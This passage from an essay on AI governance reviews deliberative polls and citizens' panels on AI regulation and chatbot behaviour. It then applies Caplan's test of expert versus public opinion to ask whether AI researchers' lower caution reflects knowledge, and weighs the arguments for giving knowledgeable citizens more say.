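The method's best-known advocate is James Fishkin, who directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University. A full version has seven steps:

1. Pollsters recruit a random sample, or at least one that resembles the population.
2. Everyone answers a first survey about policies and facts.
3. The organisers give participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Outside experts check it for balance beforehand.
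4. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups. A moderator encourages quiet people to speak and steps in if anyone is uncivil. On Stanford's online platform, software does this job.
5. Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts with competing views answers them.
6. Participants answer the survey again.
7. A control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and takes no part in the discussions.

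Deliberative polls and citizens' panels are the closest researchers come to observing an informed public, because participants learn more about AI and then say what they want, so researchers don't have to simulate informed preferences.

Opinions can change a great deal during deliberation. In a deliberative poll on five polarising issues, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40% (Colorado Politics, 2026).

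In October 2025, Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab applied the method to AI regulation. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law, which covers algorithms that make predictions or decisions about people, not chatbots. The topics included work, healthcare, housing and the legal duties of the companies involved. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the law would require companies using high-risk systems to run risk-management programmes, assess the systems' impact and give consumers certain rights.

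Of the events described here, this one comes closest to addressing how strictly to regulate AI. The lab's summary describes the design and topics but doesn't report how opinions changed. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado, which limits what the comparison can detect. If half of each group supported a proposal after the event, the margin of error on the difference between participants and controls would be about 9 points nationally and 18 points in Colorado, so only a large change would be detectable among the Coloradans.

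The participants also discussed a stricter law than the one Colorado now expects to enforce. In May 2026 the state legislature passed a bill that weakened the law and delayed its start from June 2026 to January 2027, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). The votes were 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate.

### Rising hope and stronger demands for consent

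The most detailed results come from a forum on chatbots that Meta held with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and 1,108 people in control groups. Over a weekend, participants considered 38 proposals for how chatbots should behave. The table shows their answers before and after deliberating. The last row is the average share of correct answers to five factual questions.

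| Answer | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |
| Oppose chatbots using past conversations without telling the user | 43% → 57% | 49% → 62% | 36% → 47% | 36% → 52% |
| Favour using them if the user is told and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Chatbots repeat biases in their training data | 48% → 51% | 56% → 60% | 53% → 64% | 57% → 69% |
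| Correct answers | 30% → 34% | 36% → 48% | 35% → 45% | 41% → 50% |

In every country, participants became more positive about AI, more aware of its biases and more opposed to the secret use of their data. Opposition to secret use grew more than optimism did.

Some of these increases came from people who had no opinion at first. American support for using past conversations with notice and a right to delete them rose by 10.7 points, but opposition fell by only 2.9 points. Most of the remaining rise matches a fall in "don't know" answers.

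News about AI could also have changed people's answers between the two surveys. To remove its influence, Chang and colleagues subtracted the change in the control group from the change among participants:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

A German result shows why control groups matter. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10. Support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user fell by 0.69 points among those who took part in the discussion, but it also fell by 0.50 points in the control group, which had no discussion. The estimated effect of the discussion is therefore −0.19 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

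The next table gives this effect for five proposals. An asterisk marks an effect small enough to be due to chance.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15 | −0.46* | −0.49 | −0.60 |
| Use them if the user is told and can delete them | 0.57 | 0.33* | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user | −0.52 | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.42* |
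| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 0.32* | −0.43 | 0.24* | 0.25* |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | −0.35* | 0.60 | −0.08* | 0.11* |

Deliberation increased support for giving people notice and control over their data in three of the four countries. Its effect on support for restricting what chatbots may do was mixed. Compared with the control groups, Brazilians became less willing to let chatbots give offensive answers to informed users, and Spaniards became more supportive of limiting task-based chatbots to their task, but Germans became more accepting of romantic relationships with chatbots.

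Participants didn't always choose the strictest safeguard. The share of American participants who wanted chatbots to remind users with every reply that they were talking to a machine fell from 34% before the event to 19% afterwards. In Spain, it fell from 22% to 6%. In both countries, more participants came to prefer occasional reminders or a single notice at sign-up.

Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each country. Of the 144 comparisons, 30 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven, so deliberation clearly changed some opinions. In the United States, however, only four of the 36 were significant, while chance would produce about two, so the evidence there is weaker than it appears from the before-and-after figures.

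The rise in optimism is less certain than the demand for notice because the comparison with the control groups doesn't cover optimism. Participants may have become more positive because of the news, or because they had tried a chatbot. The share who had used one rose by 7 to 12 points between the two surveys. If the event prompted them to try one, their optimism is an effect of taking part, but the briefing and the experts may have contributed little to it.

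The forum also narrowed most of the gaps in opinion between people with and without experience of AI. Non-users were generally more cautious at the start, and both groups' views shifted. In *Navigating the Future of AI*, an announcement from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, the lab's associate director, Alice Siu, said the shift towards a positive view was especially notable among people previously unfamiliar with AI. Arnesen, Tai and Serban point out in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that it is less clear how the shift varies by age, gender, education or income.

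### Automated public decisions and AI agents

A Norwegian deliberative poll provides better evidence that learning can make people more favourable to AI. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) covers the use of AI in government decisions about refugee reallocation, a welfare-to-work programme and parole. Participants were more supportive overall of using AI in these decisions after learning about the cases, according to the abstract in CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. The study had a control group that answered both surveys, so it tests the link between knowledge and support that earlier researchers had found in ordinary surveys.

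The knowledge in question was specific, and someone who learns how an algorithm might help a parole board hasn't necessarily learned how a language model works or why safety researchers worry about advanced systems. A participant might also accept an algorithm in parole decisions only if a judge could overrule it. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, an account of the wider project by the Norwegian research centre NORCE, also mentions significant concerns about AI, which varied with party and social background.

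Conditions of this kind were central to a newer event on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in the first Industry-Wide Forum, organised by Stanford's lab with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to riskier uses if the agents had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as asking for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

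Participants' optimism in this forum was tied to safeguards, which were their condition for accepting the technology. A poll that asked only whether people supported AI agents in banking could count the same participant as a supporter or an opponent, depending on which safeguards she assumed. The institute's account doesn't give figures from before the event, so it's hard to tell how many people arrived with this view. Siu said a second forum, planned for later in 2026, would cover more topics and include more companies.

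### Who attends

People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably more interested in them than most. For the Meta forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its online panels, and a third of them expressed interest. Of those the organisers then invited, 39% took part. If the people assigned to the control groups would have attended at the same rate, about 13% of those interviewed were willing to take part.

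Chatbot use is direct evidence that this group was unusual. Nearly 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event, while Pew found that only 33% of American adults used chatbots in 2024, a year later. The questions differ, since someone who has tried a chatbot once may not call herself a user, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative and say that the weighted results apply to each country's population. YouGov adjusted the samples to match the population on age, gender and education. That adjustment can't correct for interest in AI, which could affect both who attends and how they respond to what they learn.

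The control groups don't fully solve the problem. Their members also expressed interest in the event, but 74% of them finished the study, compared with 39% of the people invited to take part. Completing a second survey takes much less commitment than attending a weekend of discussions. In Germany, participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, although chance alone would produce about two such differences. Chang and colleagues reply that the differences were small and that both groups leaned the same way. Their formula also removes any difference that stays constant. But the estimate would still be biased if the attendees, who were keener, would have changed their minds more than the controls even without the event. To check this, the organisers could have sent the second survey to everyone they invited, including those who never came.

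Much larger events could reach more people. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* revives a 2004 proposal for a "Deliberation Day", on which a whole country would hold small discussions a few weeks before an election. Automated moderators make this more realistic, because nobody would have to train and pay thousands of human ones. But they could bias deliberations about AI, because people who distrust AI may stay away rather than let a computer run their discussion, and their views would then be the most likely to be missing.

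### Who pays and who writes the briefing

AI companies have backed some of these events, and they benefit when the public likes their products. But company backing can't be the whole reason that deliberation makes people more favourable to AI, because the Norwegian study, which the Research Council of Norway funded, found the same tendency.

The organisers' main protection against bias is outside review. An advisory committee checked the briefing for the Meta forum. For the Industry-Wide Forum, academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the materials for balance and accuracy. In a University of Bergen policy brief, the Norwegian researchers recommend involving diverse experts as well as balancing the written material.

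This kind of review makes crude propaganda unlikely, but reviewers can have blind spots. Meta's advisory committee also supplied many of the experts who answered participants' questions, so a risk that all its members overlooked could have been missing from both the briefing and the question session.

A related worry is that pairing every argument for a proposal with one against it makes compromise look sensible, whatever the facts. The Meta forum's results don't fit this pattern well. American participants' average rating for the secret use of past conversations started almost exactly at the middle of the scale, at 5.11, and moved away from it to 4.15 after they heard both sides.

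Outside reviewers have less influence over the choice of subject. Meta picked the four countries, and the forum's question was which principles should guide chatbots' engagement with users. That question is useful to a company that plans to sell chatbots, but even with a fair briefing, it leaves no room for the view that companies should develop them more slowly.

In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, Siu, Fishkin and their co-authors warn that competition and profit could lead large technology companies to overlook ethical problems that matter to ordinary people. They see this as a reason to involve the public in the companies' decisions. A company that hosts a deliberative event can act on the results directly, which a university can't. But public funders would be better suited to questions that companies would prefer not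 to ask.

### Whether facts or discussion change minds

A deliberative poll combines information with discussion, which is a problem here because the epistocratic argument is about knowledge. If people changed their minds because a confident group member disagreed with them, the results would show the effect of discussion, which could differ from the effect of knowledge.

The Meta forum allows a rough check. If the facts did most of the work, opinions should have changed most in the countries where people learned most. They didn't:

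- Germans improved their average score on the factual questions by 11 points and Brazilians by only 4, yet optimism rose by between 4 and 5 points in both countries.
- Spaniards and Americans both improved by about 9 points, but optimism rose by 9 points in Spain and by 5 in the United States. Eleven proposals shifted significantly relative to the controls in Spain, compared with four in the United States.

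This suggests that arguments or other participants mattered more than the facts in the quiz. But four countries are too few to establish a pattern, and five questions can't cover everything people learned in a weekend. A better test would randomly assign people either to only read the briefing or to read and discuss it.

The participants still weren't especially well informed by the end. The briefing contained every answer, but Americans answered only half the questions correctly in the second survey, and just 37% chose the accurate description of how chatbots work. Most of the improvement seems to have come from people who had previously answered "don't know", rather than from people correcting mistakes.

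Discussion also makes the results less precise than they seem. Participants met in 166 groups of about nine, and members of the same group heard the same arguments, but Chang and colleagues used tests that treat each person as independent. If the changes of opinion within groups had a correlation of just 0.05, the true margins of error would be about a fifth wider, which could make some of the weaker results statistically insignificant.

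It is also unclear how long the changes last. The Freeman Spogli Institute says the Industry-Wide Forum is meant to find informed opinion that can provide "durable steers" for a fast-moving technology, but the Meta results come from a survey after the event, not one several months later. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, examines whether people's considered judgements later influence their votes. Such an effect would be hard to show for AI, because few people choose a candidate on that issue.

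A deliberative poll is meant to find out what people want when they are informed, which can be worth knowing even if they later forget most of what they learned. It would be more worrying if they remembered the facts but returned to their old opinions, because that would suggest that something other than the facts had changed their minds.

Stanford's organisers also say that opinions that stay the same deserve attention. Someone who hears the strongest objections and still holds her view has a better-tested opinion than before, even though her survey answer is the same. A deliberative poll on the pace of AI would therefore be informative even if its result matched the national polls.

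### Citizens' panels and the missing subjects

Citizens' panels are smaller than deliberative polls, and their members often write recommendations together. The panels' reports show what a group can agree on after learning about a subject, but not how many other citizens would agree.

The People's Panel on AI in the United Kingdom came closest to the subject of advanced AI. Its first recommendation, according to the British campaign group Connected by Data (2024), was a global governing body for AI. Its other recommendations included giving citizens a central place in British AI governance, raising awareness of AI across society, training people so that changes in work leave nobody behind, and continuing the panel itself. A global body could in principle slow down AI development or deal with catastrophic risk, but it could equally write technical standards, so we can't tell from the recommendation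 what members thought about a slowdown or catastrophic risk.

The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* (2025) describes a discussion among 26 citizens about a more everyday subject, AI in public services. They talked in five groups about three imagined services, including a digital companion for pregnant women, and then completed a survey. With so few people, each one accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the survey results.

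The most important gap is therefore in the subjects organisers have chosen. The deliberations described here provide evidence of informed citizens' views on safeguards for particular uses of AI, which is part of the question of how strictly to regulate, but not on whether they would slow the development of the most advanced systems or how they would rank the risk of extinction against job losses and fraud.

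Their results don't allow a confident guess about how deliberation would change opinions on the pace of AI. Participants who become more optimistic might want faster development, while those who learn about AI's flaws might want to give regulators more time. Either change could be large. At the Meta forum, the biggest shifts in a whole country's answers were about 16 points. A shift of that size would move the share of Americans who say AI is developing too fast from 64% to either 48% or 80%.

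A briefing on catastrophic risk would also be much harder to write than one on chatbots. Experts can agree on what a chatbot does with a user's past conversations, but they disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause extinction. The organisers would have to decide how much space to give each view, and participants would have to judge between experts who know far more than they do.

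## What the findings mean for giving the knowledgeable more say

Machine-learning researchers are less inclined than the public to slow AI down, so putting them in charge of AI policy would probably mean faster development. This is a problem for anyone who favours expert rule as a way to reduce AI risk. But defenders of epistocracy can reply that if knowledge improves judgement, the gap is evidence that the public is too cautious.

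The critic and the epistocrat can agree on every poll result and still reach opposite conclusions, because the critic assumes that AI needs more caution and the epistocrat assumes that experts judge better. Opinion data can't show how much caution AI needs, but they can help show whether the gap between experts and the public comes from what experts know. If it doesn't, the epistocrat's argument fails.

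The dispute is mostly about the pace of development and the danger of catastrophe. Experts and the public gave similar answers on whether regulation will go far enough.

### Caplan's test

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, took up the same problem in economic policy in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He argued that democracies choose bad policies because voters hold mistaken beliefs about economics. Ignorance has this effect only if uninformed voters tend to make the same mistakes. If 99% of voters chose at random between two candidates, each would get about half of those votes, and the informed 1% would decide the election.

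To find such mistakes, Caplan compared voters' beliefs with the facts where the facts could settle the question. His essay for Cato Unbound, also called *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), cites a survey in which 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two biggest areas of the federal budget. For harder questions, he compared voters' beliefs with those of experts, presuming that the experts are probably right where the two groups disagree. If critics suspect the experts of bias, they can identify its source, and a statistician can then adjust for it.

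Caplan's data came from a 1996 survey of 1,510 randomly selected American adults and 250 economists. The economists were randomly selected from members of the American Economic Association who had a PhD, worked full time as economists and specialised in domestic economic policy (Caplan, *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure*, 2002). Both groups answered the same 37 questions about how the economy works. Caplan then used regression to adjust for income, recent and expected income growth, job security, party, ideology, education, age, gender and race, and attributed the remaining gap between the groups' answers to economic training.

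The gap between economists and the public remained statistically significant on 31 of the 37 questions. Self-interest, as measured by traits such as income and job security, explained less than 20% of the difference in beliefs. Adjusting for ideology seemed to widen the gap slightly, because the economists tended to be moderate Democrats but trusted markets more than the public did.

The table gives average answers to the questions about technology or regulation, on a scale from 0 to 2. A 2 means a major reason for the economy's problems in the first two rows and "good" in the last two. The adjusted gap is the difference between an economist and a non-economist who both have the public's typical traits. An asterisk marks a gap small enough to be due to chance.

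| Statement | Public | Economists | Gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| The government regulates business too much | 1.23 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.05* |
| More use of technology in the workplace | 1.57 | 1.98 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| New technology, foreign competition and downsizing, over 20 years | 1.15 | 1.92 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Economists were much less worried than the public about technology displacing workers. Adjusting for education and other traits removed about two-fifths of this gap, but because education is linked to knowledge, part of what was removed may have been due to knowledge. Economists and otherwise similar members of the public barely differed on whether there was too much regulation. Similarly, AI experts and the public disagree widely about what AI will do but very little about whether regulation will go far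 enough.

Caplan also pointed out that education makes people think more like economists. It moved answers in the same direction as economic training on 19 of the 37 questions and in the opposite direction on two. But Caplan's *What Makes People Think Like Economists?* reports that men and people with rising incomes also think more like economists. Being male or having a rising income is not a kind of knowledge, so agreeing with experts does not by itself show that someone is well informed.

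He thought that ruling out the main alternative explanations made the economists more likely to be right, but he didn't claim that his test proved them right.

### The same test for AI

Pew's published figures allow only a crude version of this test. Age, gender, and race and ethnicity explain at most about 13 points of the 36-point gap in concern between AI experts and the public. By Caplan's reasoning, we should attribute the other 23 points to knowledge unless another trait explains them. The most likely such traits are a financial stake in AI, an earlier enthusiasm for technology, and safety literacy, and none of the paired surveys described earlier adjusts for them.

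A financial stake would be hard to adjust for even with better data. Caplan could separate income from economic training because many people with high incomes are not economists. But most AI researchers earn their living from AI and few other people do, so expertise and a stake in AI nearly always go together. A study would have to seek out exceptions, such as a retired machine learning professor with no shares in AI companies, or a salesman who owns such shares but has never trained a model. For now the evidence is indirect, such as the finding that experts who work for companies trust AI companies more than other experts do.

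People may be enthusiastic about AI before they learn much about it, so their knowledge may not explain their enthusiasm. Caplan's test has the same weakness, since people who already liked markets may have been more likely to study economics, and a question about ideology would capture only part of that. Researchers could survey students before their first AI course and again when they graduate. If the students were already as hopeful as professionals in the first survey, that would suggest their training didn't make them hopeful.

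Safety literacy matters because Caplan's economists specialised in the subject they were asked about, whereas most machine-learning researchers do not specialise in catastrophic risk. If the test defined knowledge as familiarity with safety research, it might link knowledge to more caution, since Field found that experts who knew the safety terms were more worried. Self-selection could also explain that result, because experts who were already worried may have been more likely to learn the terms.

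How much anyone can learn from the gap depends on these missing controls. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that AI should develop faster than the public wants. If experts would favour this 90% of the time when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, learning that they favour it should raise her confidence to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If enthusiasm and salaries would lead them to favour it 80% of the time even when it is wrong, her confidence should rise only to 53%.

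Caplan's presumption also works best when experts agree. The average answer in the table's last row implies that at least 92% of the economists expected those changes to be good for the country. Only 56% of Pew's AI experts expected AI to be good for the country over 20 years. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey split almost evenly between faster AI progress, slower progress and the same pace. A voter who wanted to defer to AI researchers on pace could learn that they don't share the public's view, but not which policy to support.

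### What knowledge can correct

The survey questions that Caplan analysed were about how the economy works, not about which policies people wanted. A policy preference depends on beliefs about risk, but also on how much risk a person will tolerate, how large a share of the benefits she expects, and how far she trusts institutions. A simple formula shows how these combine. Someone who thinks it through would support slowing AI down if:

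q × d × w > c

- d is how much she thinks a well-run slowdown would reduce the chance of a catastrophe (her beliefs about risk).
- w is how bad a catastrophe would have to seem, compared with ordinary losses, to justify the risks she refuses to take (her tolerance of risk, with a higher w meaning less tolerance).
- q is the chance that the government would run the slowdown well (her trust in institutions).
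- c is what she would lose if AI's benefits came later (her expected share of them).

Suppose an engineer and a nurse both think a well-run slowdown would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, that the government has a 50% chance of running it well, and that a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as losing one unit of benefit. For both, the slowdown would prevent an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 5 units. If the delay would lose the engineer 10 units and the nurse 2, he should oppose the slowdown and she should support it. Neither has made a mistake, and teaching the nurse about AI would not change her mind unless it changed one of these numbers.

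The next table gives a finding from earlier surveys for each part of a preference.

| Part of the preference | Can knowledge of AI correct it? | Related finding |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about risk | Yes, where there is evidence | German adults rated AI as riskier than academics did (Brauner and colleagues) |
| Tolerance of risk | No | Perceived risk counted about half as much in the academics' overall judgement (Brauner and colleagues) |
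| Expected share of the benefits | Partly | 76% of experts and 24% of the public expected to benefit personally (Pew) |
| Trust in institutions | Only a little | 60% of university experts and 39% of company experts had little or no confidence in AI companies (Pew) |

The epistocrat's answer is strongest on beliefs about risk, since beliefs about risks and benefits explained most of the difference between the academics and the public in Brauner and colleagues' survey. But correcting a belief requires evidence. A doctor can show a worried patient how often a diagnostic tool makes mistakes. Nobody has comparable evidence about the risk of human extinction from AI, which is one reason AI researchers' estimates of it vary so widely.

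Technical knowledge cannot settle how much risk to accept. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses physics experiments that might conceivably cause a global disaster. It argues that the acceptable level of risk should not depend on the personal standards of the scientists an experiment's organizers choose to consult. Those standards may not match general opinion, or even the opinion of experts in risk analysis. Similarly, an AI researcher may know exactly how a model works, but that knowledge does not determine whether a 1% chance of extinction is acceptable.

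People who study catastrophes for a living may also have unusual values. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises the dominant approach to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable importance. An influential definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes any permanent failure to reach a very advanced stage of technology. By that definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree, although they add that an unrepresentative view isn't necessarily wrong.

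Someone with these values can be very worried about AI but still oppose stopping it. Cremer and Kemp give the example of *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord treats AI as the biggest contributor to existential risk over the next 100 years. They complain that the book recommends research into safe advanced AI instead of delaying or stopping development. They suspect the reason is either a belief that nobody can stop the technology or a wish for its possible benefits. Further evidence could correct the belief but not the wish. The same distinction may apply to the AI researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome but did not prefer a slower pace.

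Experts and the public may both be right about how much they will benefit from AI. A researcher who expects AI to make her richer and a cashier who expects to lose his job to it could both be correct. Different prospects may also explain why well-educated, high-earning professionals in the survey for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than other people did.

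Trust in institutions depends partly on facts, and most of those facts are about the institutions themselves. Someone might change her mind about a new AI agency after learning how often regulators catch dangerous products, but learning how a language model works would give her little reason to do so.

### Nuclear power, modified food and the fear of new technology

Experts have often judged new technologies to be safer than the public did. In a 2015 comparison by Pew and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 88% of the association's scientists said genetically modified food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults.

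Radiation is a more complicated case because the public doesn't fear every form of it more than experts do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012) reports that most radiation experts see nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but see medical x-rays and radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas, as more risky. The article links acceptance of a risk to trust in the people who manage the technology and to the technology's direct personal benefits, which match two of the parts of a preference set out above.

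In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed research, including studies he did with colleagues, on what makes people see something as risky. In one study, people rated how risky 30 activities and technologies were, along with features such as how familiar, voluntary, controllable and dreaded each risk was. They rated nuclear power at or near the bad end on every feature, and saw x-rays as more familiar, more voluntary and less dreaded. Across the 30 hazards, perceived risk correlated closely with dread and with how likely people thought an accident was to kill someone.

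An AI catastrophe would probably also score badly on these features, since most people did not choose the risk, cannot control it and have never seen anything like it.

One interpretation is that the public fears new technology in general, so its caution about AI is not evidence of insight into AI. Both the gap on modified food and the relative calm about x-rays, which have been around for more than a century, fit this interpretation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also found that the public was more suspicious of new technology than their master's students were.

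However, a general fear of technology doesn't explain all the results. In Caplan's data, people worried about losing jobs to technology, but the public's average answer on more technology in the workplace implies that at least 57% thought it was good for the economy. On AI, the public is no more concerned than experts about biased decisions, is less likely to expect truck drivers to lose their jobs, and expects slower progress. People who feared anything new would probably be more alarmed than experts about all of these.

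The other interpretation is that ordinary people notice things that experts leave out. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that the public's idea of risk was richer than that of most technical experts, because it included more than the number of deaths. It matters morally whether people agreed to a risk, whether they can avoid it, and whether the people who might be harmed also stand to benefit.

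The deliberative events provide some support for this view. At Meta's forum, participants became more opposed to chatbots using past conversations in secret as they learned more about AI. If their demand for consent had come from ignorance, it should have weakened as they learned. This result concerns privacy, though, not the pace of AI or the risk of extinction.

A feature of a risk can also matter morally and still lead people to the wrong policy. Fear of nuclear accidents can keep coal plants open, even though pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Dread may similarly lead people to overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, even if they are right to want a say in whether anyone takes the risk.

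A pollster could separate the two interpretations by asking the same people about AI and several other new technologies, such as gene editing. If caution about AI disappeared after adjusting for their views on the others, general fear of new technology would be the better explanation. The pollster could also describe AI systems that are equally dangerous but differ in who agreed to the risk. If people objected more when nobody had agreed, consent would be one of their concerns.

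Even if the public was wrong about genetically modified food, it may not be wrong about AI. Scientists could test those foods and largely agreed on the results, but AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and cannot test whether a system that doesn't exist yet would cause one.

### Which epistocratic arguments the data affect

Handing AI policy to AI researchers would probably bring less caution about the pace of AI development, and there is no sign that it would change much on regulation. The data therefore count most against the idea that researchers would bring more caution, a claim Brennan doesn't make. A panel of safety researchers might well be more cautious, but whoever chose its members would largely determine its conclusions.

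Brennan's proposals give more power to knowledgeable citizens, not panels of experts, so comparisons within the public are more relevant to them. These comparisons suggest that mild versions of the proposals would hardly change AI policy. In the seven-country survey, 23% of people got full marks on the quiz. If they rated the need for regulation 0.26 points higher than others on a seven-point scale, giving each of them a second vote would raise the average rating by less than 0.04 points.

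Second votes also could not overturn the majority of Americans who say that AI is developing too fast. Out of every 100 adults, 64 hold this view and 23 have high knowledge. Giving those 23 a second vote brings the total to 123. Even if none of them agreed with the majority, the majority would still have 64 of the 123 votes, or 52%. An epistocratic scheme would have to shift much more power to change the result. Allowing only the most knowledgeable to vote might do so, but there is no good evidence on how fast they want AI to develop.

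The effect of giving knowledgeable people more say also depends on which kind of knowledge a scheme rewards. In his essay for Cato Unbound, Caplan suggested giving college graduates an extra vote because well-educated voters' economic views are closer to those of economists. Judging by the seven-country survey, this would probably increase support for regulating AI but perhaps reduce the emphasis on safety, which may not be what someone worried about AI risk wants.

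These findings don't affect Brennan's jury argument, because he condemns careless decisions even when they turn out well. Some objections to epistocracy don't depend on opinion data either. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that rule by an AI that made better decisions than any human or group of humans would still deny a people the chance to build up a record of moral achievement together. If that is a good reason to value democracy, it remains one even when the knowledgeable are always right.

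Much of the debate about democratising AI also concerns questions other than who knows more. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) objects that involving more people in more decisions about AI isn't required for legitimacy, would duplicate existing institutions, would use up resources in ways that lead to injustice, is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it, and creates moral blind spots of its own. Opinion data could test only the last objection, by showing which harms the public overlooks. Himmelreich instead proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also favours indirect democratic oversight, partly because direct participation could be costly and would burden citizens.

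On the other side, Annette Zimmermann, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, responds in *How to really democratize AI* to the worry that voters may ignore scientific and technical expertise. She accepts that democracies have serious flaws but thinks that control by company boards and technical elites is worse. She argues that good decisions about AI need input about values as well as technical expertise. This fits the distinction between beliefs about risk and tolerance of it, since knowing more about AI can improve people's beliefs about risk without giving them special authority over how much risk to accept.

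The data could support a more limited role for experts, in which they estimate the risks and elected politicians decide which risks to accept. Caplan observes that the public already leaves monetary policy largely to economists. In the United States, Congress sets the goals, including stable prices and high employment, and the Federal Reserve sets interest rates. For AI, a legislature could set the highest chance of catastrophe it would accept and have experts judge whether a new system exceeded it. Cremer and Kemp likewise want to separate the study of catastrophic risks from the ethics of extinction, although they warn that risk analysis will always depend partly on values.

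This arrangement makes sense only if experts' estimates are better than the public's. Experts' forecasts of AI progress have probably been less wrong, but nobody has shown that experts are better at estimating danger. The legislature would also have to decide which experts to ask, because machine-learning researchers and safety researchers would probably give it very different estimates.
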